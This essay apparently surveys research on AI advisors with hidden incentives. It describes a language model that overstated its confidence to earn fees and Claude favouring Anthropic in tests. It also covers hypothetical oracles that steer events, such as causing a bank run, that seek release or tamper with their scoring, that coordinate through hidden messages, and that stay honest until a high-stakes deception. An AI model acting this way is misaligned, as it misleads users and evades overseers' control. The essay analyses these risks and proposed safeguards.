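Paired prompts can reveal undisclosed conflicts of interest. An auditor of the health app could swap the sponsor's name for a competitor's in the app's instructions and compare the advice over many runs. The auditor doesn't need to know the right treatment, which helps a lot where experts disagree.

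The number of runs depends on the size of the bias. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

runs of each, where *p* is the average rate of recommendation. If *p* is about 50%, a difference of 30 points takes only about 45 runs of each version, while one of 5 points takes 1,600. That is cheap for a regulator, and even a small bias can matter when an app advises millions of people.

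The auditor also needs access to the version people use. Testing the underlying model won't reveal a travel site's private instructions, and the site can change those instructions after the audit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the companies running chatbots, as well as the developers of the models, should be accountable for how the chatbots behave. Regular tests of the finished service would fit that conclusion better than a single certificate for the model.

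Fixing the bias is harder than finding it. Training usually rewards one answer at a time, but Betley and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a single estimate of the number of giraffe spots whether the bet influenced it. Many questions also have no agreed answer to reward. Sometimes removing the detail that causes the bias is easier. In another of their tests, AI agents compared answers labelled with the names of different AI models. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it in both.

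### A duty of loyalty

The law imposes fiduciary duties on people, such as trustees and company directors, who exercise judgement on behalf of someone who can't easily check it. These duties require them to put that person's interests before their own. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developers of AI assistants should have such duties too, because they control how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect its training, and the assistant invites people to rely on it over months of use.

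Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty, the most relevant to sponsors, allows developers to profit but not to let their commercial interests shape the assistant at users' expense. A developer can breach this duty without harming anyone, just as a trustee breaches it by investing a client's money in a business the trustee profits from, even if the investment succeeds. Regulators could therefore act on a conflict of interest without proving that it had made particular answers worse.

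Fiduciary law also requires the developer to remove the conflict if it can, and otherwise to prevent it from influencing decisions. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the activity. Removing the conflict might mean giving up advertising. OpenAI's separate ad system looks like an attempt to prevent influence, but Lange's argument would also apply to the people who decide how to train ChatGPT. Lange's recommendations include separating the teams responsible for keeping users engaged from those that design the assistant's behaviour, holding independent reviews, and recording the reasons for each decision.

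This is more demanding for AI than for financial advice. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, at least in principle, whereas a developer may train the assistant directly on measures of engagement. Critics of earlier proposals to impose fiduciary duties on online platforms object that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that calling platforms fiduciaries could displace stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the proposal to assistants that people use over a long period and presents it as an addition to regulation. The proposal does not cover models that people download and run themselves, and it would not cover many one-off purchases, such as the flights in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

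### Written standards for advice

Developers also publish rules for their models. According to Betley and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec said that its models should not treat revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should not favour Anthropic's interests when helping users.

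Claude's bias towards Anthropic therefore conflicts with Anthropic's own rules. Betley and colleagues suggest that the two styles of document might have different side effects. The constitution tries to give Claude good values and judgement, but it also describes Anthropic's mission and Claude's importance to the company's commercial success, so Claude might learn to care about Anthropic in ways that affect unrelated answers. The Model Spec focuses more on following instructions. This explanation would fit the results for the two model families, but the study didn't test it, and the companies' training differs in many other ways.

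A standard for advice also has to specify when an advisor should bring up its own values. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text, which its author calls very tentative. Under the draft, an AI would point out when a decision is unusually important, suggest options the user hasn't considered, and disagree openly when it has good reason to. It may raise an ethical consideration the user didn't ask about, but it should say that it is doing so. In one example, a legislative aide asks which health bills would be popular and likely to pass. Ideally, the AI ranks the bills on those criteria, then separately mentions a pandemic-preparedness bill that does badly on them but could matter enormously.

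Under this approach, the model would answer the giraffe question with its best estimate, then say that it hopes the good cause gets the money. The user would learn what the model values without getting a distorted number. The draft doesn't mention sponsors or the interests of the AI's maker, so it would need further rules to cover the patient's app. It also relies on the model to notice when its values are affecting an answer, which Claude often failed to do in the giraffe task, even as it kept revising its estimate.

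## Why would a system that only answers questions use its answers to change the world?

The biased advisors described so far gain something from the user's decision, such as a sale or a donation to a good cause. An oracle with no interest in that decision can still gain from what happens after it answers. If its objective also covers later questions, it does better when people trust it, consult it more often or give it more computing power. Even if its objective is only to answer the present question accurately, its forecast may affect the event it predicts, and it can then raise its score by making that event easier to predict.

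### Goals that reach beyond the present answer

Suppose a developer trains an oracle on past events and rewards only accurate forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that many different objectives would do equally well on that data. The oracle might learn to make each forecast as accurate as possible and ignore everything else, which researchers call myopia. It might instead learn to maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever get, in which case it would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions. If it learned to minimise its total error, it would gain when people asked fewer questions. These oracles behave identically in training, where their answers don't affect which questions come next, but they can behave differently after release, when their answers do affect later questions.

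For example, suppose an oracle maximises total accuracy and has no hostility towards the patient it advises. It can answer questions about standard doses almost perfectly, but it can't be sure whether the patient's pain will return within a year. It would score higher if the patient asked more about doses, so it might slant today's answer to encourage that. More computing power or access to more medical records would also raise its later scores, so it would have a reason to persuade a hospital to provide them.

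A fee for each use creates a similar incentive. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the AI reports high or low confidence. The user can then pay the fee or do the task herself, which is reliable but takes more effort. In the two-round version of this game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed that the AI was always honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the AI could overstate its confidence without harming its reputation. The AI can also gain by understating its confidence, because when it expects to fail, a low report leads the user to do the task herself, and she never sees the failure.

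Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts for a purely self-interested player, apparently because it underestimated how secure its reputation was. Even so, they calculate that its reporting would eliminate 68% of what users could gain by delegating. Most of that loss came from missing information, which users couldn't recover even if they understood the model's strategy. Because the model was playing an assigned role, the experiment shows how it acts when given such an incentive but doesn't show how often deployed systems have one.

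### Why a hostile advisor tells the truth for a while

Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model covers a single piece of advice from an advisor whose bias the user knows. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) covers repeated advice from an advisor whose motives the user does not know. The advisor may be a friend, which wants what the user wants, or an enemy, which gains whatever the user loses. The user can judge it only by how its earlier advice turned out. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate and valuable advice until it can profit from misleading a user who has come to trust it.

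An example shows why an enemy advisor would wait for high stakes before lying. Suppose a user asks three yes-or-no questions and, without advice, could only guess the answers. The first two questions are worth 1 point each, and the third is worth 10. The user wins the points by acting on a true answer and loses them by acting on a false one. The enemy advisor gains what the user loses, and vice versa. The user learns the truth after each decision and ignores any advisor that has lied, guessing from then on, so both sides break even on average for the remaining questions.

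| When the enemy first lies | Enemy's total |
|---|---|
| First question | 1 |
| Second question | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Third question | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 |

The enemy does best by telling the truth twice and then lying. If the 10-point question came first, it would lie immediately. When only one question remains after the current one, it should wait to lie if that last question is worth more than twice the current one, because by telling the truth now it gives up the gain from lying and also loses points by helping the user.

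The user has good reason to follow the third answer. If they start out 80% sure that the advisor is a friend, following it earns them 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average, compared with zero for guessing. But they are still only 80% sure at that point, because a friend and an enemy would both have answered the first two questions truthfully. Years of good advice about headaches may therefore reveal little about how an advisor will behave when the question is whether to have surgery. Tests meant to expose a hostile advisor are weaker for the same reason if the advisor can tell that nothing is at stake.

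An advisor that values its position can also be patient when the stakes never rise. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that fills a post for five terms. One candidate is safe but mediocre. The other is more able, but the board sees only a 1 in 3 chance that this candidate shares its aims. The board would choose the safe candidate for a single term, but it can hire the more able one for five, because even a candidate with opposed aims will behave well for the first three terms to keep the post. That candidate may misbehave in the fourth term and certainly will in the fifth. The board benefits from the good years, just as users would benefit from an AI that gave honest advice for as long as it needed them to keep using it.

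People often start with small matters when dealing with a stranger and raise the stakes as trust grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) supports this approach with a model in which the person receiving the advice, rather than the advisor, may have a hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, it is best for the stakes to rise over time, because the prospect of bigger decisions gives a biased party a reason to behave. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. With an AI advisor, the same policy could secure honest answers early on, but it would leave the most important decision until last, when the advisor no longer needs to keep its users' trust.

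In the three-question example, the user never forgives a lie, which may be hard for a patient with only one AI to consult. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated advice from the only available expert. If the user stops listening after a lie, both sides may prefer to start again, so the threat to stop isn't fully credible. The user therefore always does worse than the best result a firm threat could achieve. This matters most when the advisor's bias is moderate, since a user gains nothing by starting again with an advisor whose goals are directly opposed to theirs.

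### Rewarding accuracy

A myopic oracle that aims only for accuracy has no use for a reputation. Its developer still has to reward accurate probabilities, usually with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives honest probabilities the highest expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. If an oracle announces that an event has probability *r*, its score is twice the probability it gave to whatever then happens, minus *r*² + (1 − *r*)². When the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score works out as

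*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*r* − *q*)²

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The rest measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 when the chance is 50% to 1 when the outcome is certain. If the forecast can't change *q*, the oracle can only reduce the penalty, which it does by announcing *q*. For an event with a 30% chance, the honest forecast scores 0.58 on average, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.56.

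A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Rubi and Johannes mention online prediction markets on whether a person would find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether anyone gets in touch.

A forecast that is still correct after people have heard it is called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because the announced probability then matches what the forecaster expects to happen after the announcement. An event can have several fixed points, in which case several different forecasts would be honest.

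### The bank run

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *r*, the true chance of a run becomes

*q* = *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9)

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero and *q* equals *r*, so these are the fixed points. Putting *r* and *q* into the quadratic score gives the following results.

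| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI scores highest by announcing that a bank run is certain. This slightly exaggerates the true chance of 94.6%, but the penalty for the inaccuracy is only 0.006, and the announcement makes the outcome much more predictable than an honest forecast would. The reward therefore favours causing the run, even though the bank would probably have survived if the AI had announced 10%.

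The score does not depend on whether a run is bad. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the figures would be reversed and the AI would score highest by announcing that the bank was safe. The problem also occurs under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. Under that score, the best forecast in this example is about 97%, and the true chance of a run after that forecast is about 94%.

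Rubi and Johannes argue that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. An oracle whose objective covered only one forecast of one bank's fate would have no reason to bring about such a world. The argument is more plausible for an oracle with enormous influence whose objective covers many forecasts.

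### How common and how large the errors are

The bank example has three fixed points, but an oracle can gain by misreporting even when there is only one. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether patients will complete a treatment, and each percentage point it adds to a forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points, because an encouraging forecast motivates people. For one patient, the only honest forecast is 70%. If the oracle announces 71%, the true chance rises to 70.2%. This makes the event more predictable, which adds about 0.0016 to the oracle's expected score, while the inaccuracy subtracts only about 0.0001. The expected score keeps rising as the oracle exaggerates further, until it announces 77%, when the true chance is 71%.

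That patient benefits slightly. But for a patient whose honest forecast is 30%, the oracle scores highest by announcing 23%, which lowers the true chance to 29%. The oracle would encourage the patients who were likely to finish anyway and discourage those who were likely to give up.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero. This result leaves aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. As in the treatment example, a tiny departure from honesty barely increases the penalty for inaccuracy, which depends on the square of the error, but it shifts the event's probability in direct proportion. Honesty scores best only in special cases, such as when the honest forecast of a yes-or-no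 event is exactly 50% and the scoring rule is quadratic.

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the gap between the announced and true probabilities is at most half the influence. In the treatment example, the influence is 0.2, so the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

When there are only two outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that does this must make accuracy enormously more important for some probabilities than for others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the chance is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. Such a rule is impractical because a model trained with it might forecast very badly in the range where accuracy barely affects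 its score.

Such a rule would still favour one honest forecast over another. In the bank example, it would reward a forecast near 10% or one near 90%, depending on how the developer set it up. A developer who knows that runs are bad could choose the rule that favours 10%, but they would then be deciding which outcomes are good, and part of the appeal of an oracle was that its builders wouldn't have to do that.

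With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. Many practical questions have more than two outcomes, such as whether a patient will recover fully, recover partly or get worse.

To see how large the errors might be, the researchers simulated 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes. In each world, an oracle chose the forecast with the highest quadratic score. The forecasts differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, and by more than 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were also common in simulations with two outcomes, sometimes even when the oracle had little influence. But the worlds were random mathematical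 functions, not models of real audiences, and we don't know how strongly people respond to most forecasts.

### Would a trained oracle choose the outcome?

All of these results assume an oracle that takes its own influence into account and picks the forecast with the highest score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some kinds of training would produce a different oracle. For example, if the developer repeatedly compares the oracle's latest forecast with what happened and adjusts the forecast to match, the oracle gets credit for matching the outcome but not for making the outcome more predictable.

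In the bank example, if an oracle starts by announcing a 50% chance of a run, runs happen 47.6% of the time. It announces 47.6% next, and its forecasts keep falling until they settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, runs happen 71.8% of the time, and its forecasts rise until they settle at 90%. In neither case does the oracle learn to announce a 100% chance of a run. It ends up honest in both cases and never prefers runs, but the forecast at which training happened to start determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

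Training by trial and error could teach an oracle to use its forecasts to influence events. If the oracle publishes different forecasts and the developer reinforces whichever ones score best, it can learn that announcing 100% scores higher than announcing 90%, because the announcement itself affects the outcome. So whether an oracle would use its answers to change the world depends partly on whether its training rewards it for its effect on events.

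Training an oracle on past events doesn't determine whether it learns to report its estimated probabilities or to choose the forecasts that will score best. Its answers can't affect past events, so both approaches lead to the same answers in training. Rubi and Johannes give an example in which announcing a forecast of 80% would make the probability 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. An oracle that maximises its score would choose 80%, because the outcome is then more predictable. An oracle that only reports its estimates could give either forecast, so something else must determine which it gives.

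They see some reason to expect the second kind of oracle. Both kinds have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also do a calculation that never improves its results in training, and training may favour the simpler procedure. This is only a reasonable guess about how models learn. An oracle might also learn the goal of having its past forecasts prove accurate. If it had predicted that a patient would abandon a treatment, it could then improve its record by answering the patient's later questions discouragingly.

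Myopia might not stop copies of the same model from cooperating. If an oracle reasons that its copies will make the same choice it does, it might accept a lower score on one answer because all the copies would benefit from a shared policy of influencing people. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that ignore this link between the copies' choices, but an oracle that took it into account could behave the same way in training.

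Readers of their essay disagreed about how much to worry about this. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and asked why the essay spent so long on the alternatives. Someone defending the essay agreed that myopia was more likely than not, but pointed out that nothing in the training pushes towards it and there was no way to guarantee or test for it. Another commenter argued that RLHF, the training on people's ratings, makes models less myopic. The first commenter answered that they had meant a system that takes a plan or the state of the world and predicts what will follow, not a model trained with RLHF.

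Some of this disagreement is therefore about which systems count as oracles. Language models first learn to predict existing text, which their predictions can't change, and the case for expecting myopia and honest reporting is strongest at this stage. In RLHF, the ratings depend on what the model writes, so the case is weaker for the finished chatbots that people consult.

An oracle can do harm even if it only settles on a stable forecast. Rubi and Johannes argue that a forecast that depends on people's cooperation will usually have to look good to them. If an oracle predicts that a patient will take a drug and suffer for it, the patient won't take the drug, and the forecast fails. But this protection disappears when each person gains by acting on bad news. Someone who expects a bank run is wise to withdraw their money, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. To rule out such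 forecasts, a developer would have to keep the effects of the oracle's answers out of its training altogether, for instance by scoring it only on answers that nobody reads.

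## Can an oracle be given no stake in the effects of its answers?

If an oracle's score depends only on answers that nobody reads, the oracle can't raise that score by influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this idea in a design they called the counterfactual oracle. They pessimistically assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would send that message.

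### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Suppose a hospital asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a patient is to complete a year of treatment.

1. The oracle writes its forecast, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict, determines whether anyone ever will.
3. In most cases, the draw allows people to read the forecast. The hospital first gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then opens the forecast.
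4. In the remaining cases, the forecast stays hidden for good. An automated system waits to see whether the patient completes the treatment, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is what actually happens and *S* is the scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. If the draw hides a share *h* of answers, the expected reward is

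*h* × (expected score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *h*) × 0

The answer's effect on its readers matters only in the second term, which is zero whatever they do. In the first term nobody reads the answer, so it can't change the outcome, and the oracle does best by giving its honest estimate. A message urging the staff to release the oracle would get no reward if they read it and would score badly as a forecast if they didn't. A fixed reward for every answer that people read would work as well as zero, because the oracle would get it whatever it wrote.

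*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this with a different method. Its diagrams show a system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. The paper proves that a system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to its reward. With an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, so the oracle has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it. A counterfactual oracle always lacks one of these arrows. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed, so there is no arrow from the world to the reward, and when the answer stays hidden, there is no arrow from the answer to the world.

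This result holds only if the diagram includes every real connection. A reader of the essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* objected that an oracle might look for ways to tamper with the scoring system, which is a physical machine. An oracle that learned to maximise the recorded score would have a reason to tamper, while one that learned to match the true outcome would not. Training can't distinguish the two, because they give the same answers as long as no tampering occurs. The essay also describes an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI to take control of its scoring, and so might give whatever answers it expects the new scorer to reward.

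### The cost of hiding one answer in a hundred

If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the hospital loses only 1% of its forecasts, but the oracle gets feedback on only that 1%. If the oracle needs 1,000 scored forecasts to become reliable and the hospital asks 200 questions a day, collecting them would take 500 days.

| Share of answers hidden | Questions needed | Time to ask them | Patients left without a forecast |
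|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 500 days | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 50 days | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 10 days | 1,000 |

The hospital must then wait another year for the last outcomes. The number of patients left without a forecast is the same in every row, so hiding a smaller share of the answers only makes the training take longer.

The hospital could save time by first training the oracle on old records, whose outcomes it can't affect, and then using hidden answers to keep it up to date. Because the hospital chooses which answers to hide at random, after the oracle has given them, the scored questions are a fair sample of all the questions people ask. A high average score on the hidden answers is therefore good evidence that the others are accurate too, at least as forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them.

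Some questions require users to act without seeing the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If doctors would give the drug only after a favourable forecast, the hidden cases would produce no outcome to score. The hospital would have to treat some patients without the advice it had asked for.

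### A forecast for a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When investors read a forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. But when it published a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. The only forecast that would have been correct after publication was 10.5.

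Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw. People consult an oracle to act on its answer, so a forecast that assumes they never learn the answer describes a situation they won't be in. The patient who asks about completing treatment wants to know what will happen now that they have asked.

The objection is strong for questions like that one, but the answers to many questions, such as how often a drug damages the liver, don't depend on who reads them. Even when readers do affect the outcome, the error differs from those in the previous section because the oracle gains nothing by choosing it. A counterfactual forecast could still set off a bank run if the honest figure alarmed people, but the oracle would have no reason to prefer an alarming figure. A user who knows roughly how readers react can also correct for the reaction,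 as investors could in the company example.

Ordinary training may not produce this kind of forecast. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle trained on past events might learn to predict either the real world or a counterfactual one, because its training data fit both.

### When other oracles answer too

A patient whose forecast stays hidden will probably ask another AI, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. Hiding the answer was meant to make the first oracle forecast a world free of oracles, but if it can anticipate that the patient will read a second oracle's answer, its best forecast is for a world in which that happens.

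The problem also arises if nobody asks twice. Suppose two companies run separate counterfactual oracles that forecast the same share price, and each hides 1% of its answers at random. When one oracle's answer is hidden, investors can still read the other's 99% of the time, so each oracle learns to predict a market that the other has moved. If the two forecasts are similar, they could converge on a self-fulfilling one, even though neither oracle gains from the effect of its own answer.

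The companies could solve this by sharing one random draw, so that their answers to a question are all hidden together. This would leave 1 question in 100 uninfluenced by any of their answers, compared with 1 in 10,000 when two companies draw separately. But a shared draw requires rival companies to cooperate, and the answers of a single popular oracle outside the agreement would still influence outcomes.

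Very capable oracles might also cooperate without communicating. Each could hide instructions in its answer for building a system that would later reward every oracle that had done the same. An oracle could then benefit from another's answer even if no one saw its own. This would work only if people followed the instructions and, as with the cooperating copies in the previous section, each oracle treated the others' choices as linked to its own.

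### Separating what people said from what is so

The counterfactual oracle learns from the results of its own forecasts and hides some of those forecasts so that they can't affect the results. The Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't learn from the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor. The Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

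Ordinary language models may pick up people's goals and flattery from the text they learn to predict. The Predictor's training data instead separate what somebody said from what is true. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. For each claim in the data, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it.

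The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the evidence. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe for the liver. The manufacturer's leaflet calls it safe, as leaflets do for 95% of safe drugs and 80% of unsafe ones. The probability that the drug is safe is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

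Now suppose a direct measurement also finds no damage, a result that occurs with 90% of safe drugs and 20% of unsafe ones. The probability rises to

(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.84

A model that imitated leaflets would have called the drug safe from the start. The Predictor would give the leaflet little weight because leaflets for unsafe drugs contain much the same claims.

The labelling is a large unsolved part of the design, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. On many subjects, nearly all the available text consists of claims, so the Predictor would have few confirmed facts to learn from. They expect the Predictor to work out the facts anyway, because a single fact can explain many people's claims, but they present this as an assumption to test. They also don't want the Predictor to start as an existing language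 model, so developers can't just convert today's chatbots.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence which model the developers end up with. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward it for what happens after it answers, or choose between two versions by comparing their results after release. They may use the observed effects of its answers only as data for a new training run. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for misjudging the risk of a disaster, but cannot reward it for causing or preventing one.

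They also give a mathematical version of this requirement. If two futures are equally likely given the past, then swapping their labels throughout should make no difference to how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor that fully satisfied this condition couldn't steer the marker towards a point on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching point on the left. But it could steer the marker towards the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre unchanged. The condition therefore rules out many hidden preferences but not all of them, and it is hard to verify by watching how a model behaves.

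Some forecasts will still change the events they predict. For these, separate software called the scaffold queries the Predictor about what would happen if a given figure were announced, and searches for a figure that would remain correct after the announcement. If there are several such figures, the scaffold selects one by a written rule that outsiders can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The answer can still determine whether a bank survives, but the people who write the rule control which answer is given.

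### A guardrail for risky answers

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. People describe a harmful event in words, and the Predictor estimates the probability of that event twice, once assuming the scaffold releases the answer and once assuming it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, a rise in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

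This comparison treats silence as the safe option, but silence isn't safe for a patient who asks whether they have taken an overdose. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05, the guardrail would release them all, but together they could raise the risk from 0.1% to about 13%. A developer would have to check the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

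The guardrail is also no better than the Predictor behind it, which might underestimate the harm. The safety theorem addresses this by limiting the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous here if its answers would raise the risk of the chosen harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ dangerous share × training multiplier

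The dangerous share in the formula is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how closely they match the training target. The training multiplier is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous fraction of any group. If the dangerous share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

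Bengio and colleagues expect the dangerous share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 1 in 10^20,000.

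The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often share a cause. For example, a Predictor that failed to recognise emotional dependence could misjudge all 10,000 messages. The appendix acknowledges a related weakness, that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to barely affect the training score.

The argument for a small training multiplier is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours harm. Training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards for other reasons. Nobody can currently compute the multiplier or the dangerous share directly. The proof is only a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Researchers could refute a claim that the dangerous share is small by finding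 many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. Randomly sampling untrained networks is also of little use for studying groups that match the target closely, because almost no untrained network belongs to one.

The theorem leaves out several other sources of harm:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who misuse accurate answers
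- hostile questions designed to trick the system
- a dataset or prior that somebody has engineered to cause harm
- agents built on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that affect one another

It also measures danger by the ideal posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't count.

Bengio and colleagues report no working Predictor and leave experiments to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the organisation developing the Scientist AI, announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The evidence for the design is therefore still theoretical, and it isn't known how a Predictor trained this way would compare in accuracy with an ordinary language model.

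### Making predictors compete

People could also read every forecast and change how they score it to remove the incentive. Suppose a patient is choosing between two treatments and asks an oracle for the chance of relief with each. Each forecast assumes that the patient takes the treatment it describes, so acting on the forecast won't make it wrong. But the oracle can now gain by misleading the patient about which treatment is better.

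Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If the oracle is honest, the patient chooses A and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A works for only 20%, the patient chooses B and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56, because the result of B is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one expert advises a person who always picks the option that looks best.

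*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids that result by using two or more predictors. With two, each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the patient towards it. For each treatment, the patient believes the more favourable forecast, then chooses the treatment that looks better. The table shows how one predictor does against an honest rival.

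| What the predictor reports | Patient's choice | Predictor's expected score minus rival's |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | A | 0 |
| A works for 20% | A | −0.22 |
| B works for 90% | B | −1.19 |

If both predictors claimed that A works for 20%, the patient would choose B and both would score zero. But either could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie isn't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the patient takes the treatment they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that treatment. This result is possible only with this kind of zero-sum scoring.

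In a simple simulated environment, predictors trained this way didn't learn to manipulate, even when the environment rewarded it. The training also removed manipulation a model had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the original incentive did.

Unlike hiding answers, the method doesn't use any up, but the user must be able to list the options and check the outcome. Predictors also have little reason to be precise about treatments that nobody takes. The main proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knew much more than its rival about treatment B, it could expect to win by more when patients chose B, so it might again have a reason to steer them toward B.

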